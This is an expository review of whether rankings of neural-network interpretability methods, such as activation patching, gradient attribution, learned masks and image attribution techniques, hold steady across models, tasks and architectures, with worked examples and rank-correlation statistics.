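# Whether rankings of interpretability methods stay stable across models and tasks

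## What interpretability methods are ranked on, and what a stable ranking means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior. Much of this work relies on localization methods, which score parts of a network by how much they matter for a given behavior. Researchers usually compare the many available methods by running them on a few small language models and simple tasks, then ranking them from best to worst. Someone who wants to inspect a larger model, or a behavior that nobody has studied, can rely on that ranking only if the order stays the same when the model or task changes.

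### Components, circuits and the IOI task

Most of the models in these comparisons are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vectors, where later layers can use them. A component is any part that one can score or switch off, whether a head, an MLP layer, or a connection between two of them. Its activation is its output on a particular input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

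One of the most studied test tasks is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

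A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that does roughly this. A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a task, and theirs has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and mark that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Some heads push against the right answer. Backup name movers take over the copying only when the regular name movers are knocked out, and knocking out all the regular ones reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

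### Activation patching and faithfulness

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in output. For IOI this takes three runs. The first run uses the original sentence and gives a logit difference in favor of "Mary". For the next run, the experimenter changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and saves all the activations. In the third run, the experimenter uses the original sentence again but replaces one head's activation with its value from the second run. If the logit difference shrinks, that head carried some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Repeating the third run for every head gives 144 scores.

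In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish noising from denoising. Noising copies activations from the altered sentence into the original one to test which components are necessary for the behavior. Denoising copies them from the original into the altered sentence to test which components are enough to restore the answer. The two can give different results. If the output requires components A and B together, noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If A or B is sufficient by itself, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the behavior. The name movers and their backups come close to this second case, so a name mover can look less important under noising than it is.

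The choice of altered sentence also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that replacing all three names with unrelated ones exposes every component the task involves, whereas a narrower change traces one property, such as which name is the indirect object. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), treats the altered input as part of the task's definition. If a random name replaces one of the originals, the model's task is to prefer the right name to a random one, rather than to tell Mary and John apart.

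Once a method has scored the components, a researcher can keep the top scorers as a circuit and test it. Faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside it is replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with average activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio instead:

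faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer to the original input and the right answer to the altered one. C is the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component replaced. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. The benchmark's two summary scores, CPR and CMD, take this ratio over many circuit sizes. A value near 1 does not establish that the circuit is the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit, but the smaller circuit and the full model diverged when they knocked out the same heads in each.

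### The families of method

Exact patching measures the effect of one component at a time, so it needs a separate run for each and can miss effects that appear only when several components change together.

Gradient attribution estimates the same effects much faster. A gradient describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation, and one calculation gives the gradients for all components. Attribution patching uses these gradients to approximate every patching result in a few runs. A refinement based on integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs.

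Learned-mask methods choose a circuit through training. They give each connection an adjustable weight, then train the weights to preserve the model's behavior while switching off as many connections as possible. They therefore select connections jointly instead of scoring each one separately.

A featurizer maps a model's activations to units meant to match concepts, since a concept may be spread over many activation values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns these units without labels, by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesized algorithm and trains directions to match one of its variables, such as the stored position of the repeated name.

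Steering adds a vector to the model's activations during a run to push the output toward a behavior such as a more formal tone. Researchers judge it by how much the output changes in the intended direction and how much it harms the model's other behavior. Steering methods and circuit-finding methods have no score in common, so a ranking is only meaningful among methods scored on the same test.

### Which changes a ranking has to survive

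Every ranking comes from one or more cells, each pairing one model with one task. Ranking stability is the degree to which methods keep their order from cell to cell, even if their scores change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ranking language models by their cultural values. In that study, the models kept their order across topics, roles and languages even where absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

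Cells can differ from one another in several ways. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Moving from GPT-2 small to a larger model of another family changes all three, as well as the model's abilities, so a change in the ranking is hard to explain. Retraining the same architecture on the same data from another random seed changes very little. Several sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, come with nine such seeds. If the ranking changes between seeds, a result from a single training run is weak evidence even about that architecture, and differences between families become hard to interpret. Changing the task keeps the model fixed but changes the prompts, the altered inputs and often the answer format. A ranking that is stable under one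 of these changes may not be stable under the others.

Whether a ranking is stable is a separate question from whether the methods' outputs agree. *Position* (2026), a paper on models trained on DNA, correlates the importance scores that five interpretability methods give to the same sequences and reports low agreement. This result doesn't show which method is best, or whether the best one stays best. Even a single method can return different results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure but appeared to do the same computation in the tests they ran. Two methods may therefore select different connections and score equally. They may also swap ranks because of a few connections, even if they agree on nearly all the others.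 Whether different networks contain the same circuits is a further question, called universality.

### Rank correlation, concordance and regret

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (order reversed) to 1 (order identical). With n methods and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The invented scores below, for four methods on three cells, show how it behaves. Higher is better.

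| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Between cells 1 and 2, A and B swap places while C and D stay put. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The winner has changed, even though most readers would call 0.8 a strong correlation. Swapping only C and D, at the bottom, would also give 0.8 but leave the winner in place. With only four methods, a ρ of 0.8 is also easy to reach by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders have a ρ of at least 0.8 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings will correlate that strongly one time in six.

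Weak methods inflate the rank correlation. If two methods that rank fifth and sixth in every cell are added, the same swap at the top gives a correlation of 0.94. A benchmark that includes random baselines can therefore have a very stable ranking overall even when its leading methods swap ranks.

For more than two cells there is Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance. Each of m cells acts as a judge and ranks the n methods. Add up the ranks each method received, take the squared deviations of these totals from their mean, and call the sum S. Without ties,

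W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

In the table the rank totals are 5, 4, 9 and 12, which gives S = 41 out of a possible 45 and W = 0.91. W is 1 under perfect agreement, but it stays above 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the conversion W = ((m − 1)r + 1)/m, where r is the average rho over all pairs of m judges. When r is 0, W is still 0.5 for two cells and 0.33 for three, so a reported W is hard to interpret without the number of cells. High concordance can also be uninteresting, because W measures only whether the judges agree, not whether what they agree on matters. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) makes this point in a worked example with six network architectures as the judges.

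Unlike these two statistics, regret accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. It is the score lost by using the method that won on one cell instead of the method that wins on the current cell. A researcher who picks A because it won on cell 1 loses 0.01 on cell 2 and 0.35 on cell 3. The methods rank in the same order on cells 2 and 3, so rho with cell 1 is 0.8 for both. But the loss on cell 2 is negligible and may be sampling noise, while the loss on cell 3 is most of the gap between a good method and a poor one.

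An auditor with time to run only one method gains nothing from a correct ordering of third and fourth place, so regret is more useful to them than rank correlation. Developers in reinforcement learning face the same choice when they must pick one decision policy from several before trying any of them. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports both measures, treating regret as the final criterion for picking the best policy and rank correlation as a guide to which candidates to examine further. For an auditor who has time to try several methods, the relevant measure is regret at k, which *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as the gap between the best option overall and the best among the k that looked most promising. In the table, an auditor who carries both A and B over from cell 1 has zero regret in every cell, provided there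 is some way to tell which of the two did better on the new cell.

Regret also has drawbacks. It depends on the scale of the score, so a loss of 0.1 on one task may not be comparable to a loss of 0.1 on another. Regret is also small when every method does badly.

### Why small models became the test bed

The most obvious reason is the compute and memory required. Exact patching needs a run for every component, so patching a model's connections takes far more runs than patching its heads. Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching took too long on their larger models, and that one mask-based method needed too much memory. Their largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, has almost 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Patching also requires access to a model's weights, because it overwrites activations in the middle of a run, and companies that sell access to their strongest models do not generally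 release those weights.

Researchers also choose a model and task because earlier work has used them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives typical reasons for choosing IOI on GPT-2 small: the answer is a single token and easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier circuit analyses are available for comparison. Each new study adds to the earlier work, which makes the same model and task more attractive for the next study. Mueller and colleagues worried that this leads researchers to tune their methods to a narrow set of problems, so they included two tasks that had been studied little or not at all. GPT-2 small was not useful there because it gets nearly all of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and a circuit for a task means little in a model that cannot do the task.

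Wang and colleagues defended the narrow focus by comparing GPT-2 small to the species that biologists study closely to learn about others. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that acted directly on the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

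## Why a method can win on one model and lose on another

Every localization method depends on an assumption about the network. Exact activation patching picks good circuits if the effects of separate components add up. Gradient methods are accurate if the output changes roughly linearly with an activation. A network can meet an assumption on one task and violate it on another, so the methods' ranking can change even when all of them are run correctly.

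### What each method computes

Let m be the measure of the behavior, such as the logit difference. Let a(x) and a(x′) be a component's activation on the original input x and on the altered input x′. Exact activation patching measures the component's indirect effect:

effect = m(x, with a(x′) in place of a(x)) − m(x)

A negative effect means that the behavior became weaker. The value is exact for any network, but it measures the effect of changing only one component, whereas a faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. Choosing a circuit by single effects works best when patching several components changes the output by about the sum of their separate effects. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition node additivity.

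Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

estimate = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at x

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the slope at the original input stays constant all the way to the altered one. For a connection, the formula multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component on a pair of inputs. The estimates are accurate if m is close to linear between a(x) and a(x′).

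Integrated gradients uses the average slope at Z points between the two inputs:

estimate = (a(x′) − a(x)) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at points k = 1, …, Z

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, the version for connections. It mixes the sentences' input embeddings (the vectors that represent their tokens) in five proportions, and the network computes all other activations from each mixture. A slower version mixes the activations directly, one layer at a time. Accuracy depends on the number of mixtures and on whether the slopes along the path they form resemble those between the original and the patched activation.

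Learned-mask methods give each connection e a weight θₑ between 0 and 1. The connection carries that share of its original activation, and the altered activation makes up the rest. Training then minimizes

D(full network, masked network) + λ Σₑ θₑ

where D measures how far apart the two networks' output probabilities are and λ is a price on keeping connections. The result depends on whether training finds a good solution and whether λ suits the network. Mueller and colleagues tried six values of λ, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, before settling on 10⁻³ for the mask method in their benchmark.

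In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe earlier mask methods as compute-intensive, unstable and hard to tune. Their method, MAttr, has no λ. Each training step keeps a random number k of components, so a single run learns to rank components by importance for circuits of every size. They prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the scores are, on average, equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training can then correct the scores to account for interactions between components.

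### Saturation

Suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with the activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. On the original input a is 3, and patching sets it to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. Attribution patching estimates the change as 0 because the gradient at a = 3 is 0.

Integrated gradients with five midpoints takes the slope at 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change in a, which is −3, gives −1.2. The table repeats the calculation for other starting values and for the reverse direction.

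| Change in a | True change in output | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, five midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0 to 3 | +1 | +3 | +1.2 |

If a starts at 0.8, both estimates are exact and the two methods tie. The gap between the methods therefore depends on how saturated the model is, meaning how many of its activations lie on flat parts of such curves. The error also changes how components are ranked. If a second component contributes 0.5 to the output and loses all of it under patching, attribution patching ranks it first when a starts at 3, although the first component has twice the effect. When a starts at 0.8, attribution patching ranks the two correctly.

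Integrated gradients also has a weakness, because its result depends on where the points lie. Hanna and colleagues' formula places each point at the end of its interval nearer the original input, which gives −0.6 instead of −1.2 in the example. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because their error shrinks with the square of the number of points, while the error of endpoints shrinks only in proportion to that number. Both versions approach −1 as the number of points grows. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that the gradients adjust, to avoid flat regions.

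Attention heads can saturate in the same way. The softmax function turns a head's raw attention scores into weights between 0 and 1, and it is nearly flat close to both ends. If a head puts a weight of 0.99 on one token and patching lowers that token's score by 8, the weight falls to about 0.03, but the gradient estimate is about 0.91. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in the model Pythia-12B, and fixed most of them by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Saturated attention matters less in some cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a whole hidden state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so saturation could cause little error there.

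Attribution patching can also fail when a component's effects nearly cancel. A component may raise the output directly by 2.0 and lower it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 10%, the estimate is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduced this error by blocking the gradient at one layer at a time and averaging the results. This correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to individual pairs of inputs. Attribution patching may therefore be accurate enough without the correction on a large dataset, even if it isn't on a single prompt.

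*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) varied the degree of saturation in networks with known inner workings. As saturation rose, scores from a single gradient deteriorated, while those from integrated gradients deteriorated much less. The experiment isolates saturation as the cause, although its networks are far simpler than a language model.

Hanna and colleagues found that the advantage of integrated gradients over plain attribution patching varied by task in GPT-2 small. Circuits found with integrated gradients were more faithful by about 0.1 on a task that asks for an end year later than the start year, and by at least 0.2 on naming the country a capital belongs to. On matching a verb to its subject, plain attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 connections, partly because it selected many heads with no incoming connection.

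Saturation may not explain all of this. Integrated gradients did not consistently estimate the exact patching effects more accurately, and its ranking of all connections was further from exact patching's. But it agreed better with exact patching on the top 50 or so connections, which matter most in a small circuit.

### Redundancy

Suppose a model has two heads with outputs h₁ and h₂, and its output is min(h₁ + h₂, 1). Both heads are 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, and either alone is enough to make the output 1. Patching only one head leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Exact patching therefore gives both heads a score of 0, even though they are the only two components that matter. Patching both together lowers the output to 0, so a method that scores sets of components can find them.

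Attribution patching also gives 0 on this example, because a sum of 2 lies on the flat part of the curve. EAP-IG mixes the two inputs, which moves both heads at once. The sum falls from 2 to 0 and the slope is 1 over the second half of the path, so with enough points each head gets a score of about −0.5. EAP-IG therefore detects both heads, which the exact method misses, even though it is an approximation. A learned mask will tend to keep one head and discard the other, since one is enough to match the output and keeping the second adds to the penalty.

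*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the effect from noising (patching altered activations into the original run) equals the effect from denoising plus an interaction term. In the two-head example, denoising one head restores the full output of 1 and noising it reduces the output by 0, so the interaction is −1. The size of the interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance everything that bypasses it moves, times the curvature of the rest of the network, so it is zero if the rest of the network is linear over that range.

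They measured these terms for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on IOI. One name mover head ranked first under denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.29. Four backup heads ranked between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising. But denoising missed nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name or pass on its position, because the altered sentence contains no repeated name.

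A low score under noising doesn't prove that a head has a substitute. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, so testing every set is impossible. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which samples sets of components, patches all the components in each set at once, and learns which ones tend to belong to sets with large effects. It can also hold later components at their original values so that backups cannot compensate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 under ordinary noising, compared with 0.14 for the primary name movers. With compensation blocked, the primary name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

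### Cost

Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so patching each one exactly on 1,000 sentences takes more than 32 million passes. Larger models have more components, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components because each component can connect to every later one. Each pass also takes more compute. For single neurons, Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching needs three passes regardless of the number of components, and integrated gradients multiplies this by roughly the number of points at which it computes gradients.

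Mueller and colleagues left exact patching and the mask method out of tests on their larger models because the methods exceeded limits of a week of running time or the 80 gigabytes of memory on one GPU. A method that wins on GPT-2 small may therefore be missing from the ranking on a model with 8 billion parameters, so the second-best method takes first place without having improved. Heavy computing demands can also weaken the results of a method that does run. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples than the other methods, and they suggest this as one reason it did not always win where it was tested.

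These limits depend on the unit of analysis and on the algorithm. Patching only the attention heads of Llama-3.1 8B took 97 minutes in the slowest case *Slaying the Hydra* reports, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching, so which method is faster depends on model size. MAttr, which also runs on Llama-3.1 8B, led Mueller and colleagues' benchmark when Arora and colleagues published the method. Two older mask methods need about 50 times as much compute as MAttr because they train separate masks for different circuit sizes. Exact patching also remains practical as a second step. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to pick candidates and then patch only those, which removes false positives but cannot recover a component the first step missed.

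### Several circuits for one behavior

The argument so far depends on the assumption that each behavior has one right circuit, which a method either finds or misses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each possible circuit as a separate network, with the rest of the original network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of the 85 could be read as a sequence of logical operations in 536 different ways. The criteria for a good explanation therefore do not single one out, a problem called non-identifiability.

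Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit explanations in a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though their search skipped the densest circuits. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, up to about four operations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

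It is less clear whether this carries over to language models. Hanna and colleagues argued that a circuit "should be relatively unique" if it is both faithful and complete, meaning that it includes every important component, even those that hurt performance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports this in a case like the two redundant heads. A circuit with either head, or with both, matches the model's output. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, one for each head. But if the circuit must also predict what happens when an experimenter sets each head separately, only the circuit with both heads passes. A stricter test can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but it requires more interventions.

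*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The toy result therefore applies to real models, but to a degree that depends on the model and the question.

Some of the variation between circuits is noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data, from instability due to small samples or approximation error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to reduce this instability by finding circuits that stay the same when the set of examples changes.

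Researchers disagree about how much the differences between circuits matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the different circuits they found did the same computation, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two studies varied different things, so both results may be right.

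If several circuits are equally valid, a benchmark that measures overlap with one reference circuit can penalize a method for finding a different one. Measuring faithfulness avoids this, but the ranking of nearly tied methods depends on details such as how the score accounts for circuit size.

The best method also depends on the purpose. One head is enough for a compact explanation of the two-head model, but switching the behavior off requires both. MAttr trains by patching everything outside the circuit, and JuntaLearner by patching the circuit itself. When *Slaying the Hydra* compared them, MAttr was relatively stronger at preserving a behavior and JuntaLearner at removing it. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the model.

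### When rankings should hold

Integrated gradients should usually rank above plain attribution patching, but by a margin that depends on saturation. In models and tasks with little saturation, the two will be nearly tied, and noise may swap their order. A swap lowers the rank correlation but causes little regret, so integrated gradients is a fairly safe choice for a new combination of model and task.

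A first-place ranking for exact patching should be less stable, because it depends on how strongly components interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tracked this interaction by correlating each model's rankings of heads under noising and denoising. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 when the altered sentence differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On IOI, it was 0.92 when the altered sentence swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. Using a different altered input can therefore change a ranking even if the model and the task's name stay the same.

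The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the end-year task in GPT-2 XL. If this pattern holds more widely, success on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that scoring components one at a time will work on larger models.

Rankings from artificial test networks should transfer poorly to trained models for a related reason. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer, so researchers know the network's circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 such networks. Exact patching has an advantage on these networks that it may lose on a trained model.

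For learned methods, the ranking should depend on tuning as well as on the model. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that integrated gradients and other methods with the same two formal properties can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to small changes in its input. The theorem doesn't cover methods that train directly on the quantity of interest, so learned methods could in principle adapt to each new model.

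A learned method can win on a model only if its settings suit that model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, holding all later components fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the score for removing one behavior without harming others, but lowered the other two scores. A learned method that keeps the settings from its first model should therefore have a less stable rank than one that researchers retune for each combination of model and task.

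## Image classifiers: method rankings compared across architectures and datasets

The oldest direct tests of ranking stability come from image classification. They compare attribution methods, which score every pixel by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Most of the models tested are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across an image, and some are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them like tokens.

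### Scoring a method by deleting pixels

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so experimenters delete pixels in order of the scores a method gives them and record the model's accuracy. Under the "most relevant first" protocol (MoRF), they delete the highest-scoring pixels first. Accuracy should then fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. Under "least relevant first" (LeRF), they start with the lowest-scoring pixels, so a larger area is better. A method that finds a few crucial pixels but orders the rest almost at random will do well on MoRF and badly on LeRF.

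An image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because information is missing. ROAR addresses this by retraining the model on images with the same pixels removed, but retraining takes a lot of compute, and the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. ROAD skips the retraining and fills the removed region with noisy estimates from neighboring pixels. In the experiments that introduced ROAD, this brought the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and the least relevant first (LeRF) into agreement, but those experiments covered only two similar CNNs on two datasets.

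### Changing one thing at a time

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using a benchmark called Meta-Rank. It covers eight methods: plain gradients, Input×Gradient (the gradient times the pixel's value), integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLift, deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Guided Grad-CAM. The models are six CNNs: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121. The four datasets contain aerial and satellite images, food, scenes, and everyday objects (ImageNet). Scoring 13 pairings of model and dataset with both protocols gave 26 rankings.

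The researchers measured agreement using three of the models on three of the datasets, changing one factor at a time. They called a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Pairs of rankings | Pairs with a correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Protocol (MoRF or LeRF) | 9 | 0 |

Rankings correlated strongly between architectures in only two cases, both comparing ResNet-18 with Inception-v4 on food images. Some methods changed rank substantially between architectures or datasets. LRP was the worst method for Inception-v4 on ImageNet under MoRF, but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19. For VGG-19, guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but ranked third from last on food images.

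However, the 0.8 threshold is strict. With eight methods, two unrelated rankings would exceed it only about 1% of the time, so two rankings can fall below it and still be quite similar.

ROAD did not solve the problem. Duan and colleagues applied it with both protocols to ResNet-18 on satellite images and Inception-v4 on food images. None of the six correlations was strong, and simple pixel deletion did no worse than ROAD.

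Rankings were much steadier within one training run. For ResNet-18 on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the training data each differed from the ranking after 200 in only one respect. This is an easy test because the learning rate gradually falls during training, so the network changes little toward the end. A second run from another random seed would be more informative.

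Meta-Rank also combines the 26 rankings into one leaderboard. If P is the share of rankings in which method p beats method q, their scores κ should satisfy

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P)).

Input×Gradient came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLift with 1.08. Deconvolution came last with −3.97. The scores imply that Input×Gradient has a probability of only about 0.56 of beating integrated gradients, but beats deconvolution almost always. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for choosing between good ones.

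### From convolutional networks to transformers

Meta-Rank left out transformers. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) included them in its benchmark, LATEC, and reached a more favorable conclusion. LATEC applies 17 methods to images, 3D volumes and 3D point clouds, with three datasets and three architectures for each data type. It uses 20 metrics, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

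Method rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures. For the fourteen methods that work on both CNNs and transformers, the published faithfulness ranks on images have a correlation of 0.72 between the two architectures. Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over many reference images, and DeepLIFT SHAP are the top two methods on both. The main exceptions to this stability were LRP, which needs different rules on transformers, and Grad-CAM and its relatives, which build a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers.

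Averaging explains part of the difference from Meta-Rank. LATEC's ranks combine 11 faithfulness metrics and three datasets, which evens out much of the variation that Duan and colleagues measured. The correlation is also higher because LIME and Kernel SHAP, which fit a simple linear model to the network's responses to masked images, did badly on both types of network. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.58.

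*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found larger shifts in method rankings. The study compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, whose image encoder is a transformer trained to match images with text. It used ImageNet and ten medical datasets, and averaged each method's rank over six metrics. The table gives the overall order on each model, renumbered from 1 to 11 because the published ranks skip some numbers.

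| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Plain gradients | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Blur IG | 5 | 4= | 9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6 | 2 | 6= |
| IG-IDGI | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 9 | 4= | 8 |
| Guided IG | 10 | 9 | 6= |
| Random-direction IG | 11 | 11 | 11 |

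SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first on ResNet-50 but tenth on ViT-Base. The method rankings correlate at 0.35 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, 0.58 between ResNet-50 and CLIP, and 0.42 between ViT-Base and CLIP. Without random-direction IG, a deliberately weak baseline, the correlations drop to 0.13, 0.44 and 0.23. All of these figures are imprecise because they come from so few methods. With 11 methods, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.8.

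Averaged over the six kinds of image in the study, SmoothGrad ranks slightly better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (mean rank 4.7 against 5.0, where lower is better) but much worse on ViT-Base (6.8 against 3.6). Someone who picked SmoothGrad based on the ResNet-50 results would therefore lose 3.2 places on ViT-Base, while someone who picked Grad-CAM based on the ViT-Base results would lose only 0.3 of a place on ResNet-50.

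Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, reasoning that the two share an architecture. But their supplement lists 16-pixel patches for ViT-Base and 32-pixel patches for CLIP, so training was not the only difference.

On ImageNet, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on ResNet-50 but had the same insertion and deletion scores as plain gradients on both transformers. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only in how it passes gradients through ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Standard vision transformers use a different activation function, so the two methods give the same result.

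### Disagreement between metrics

Two of the six metrics in that study, deletion and insertion, closely resemble the deletion protocols. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the model's confidence, while insertion starts without the image's content and restores those pixels first. The published ImageNet scores can be used to compare the effects of changing the architecture and changing the metric.

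| Comparison on ImageNet | Rank correlations |
|---|---|
| Insertion, between pairs of models | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Deletion, between pairs of models | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| Insertion and deletion, on the same model | −0.15 to 0.46 |

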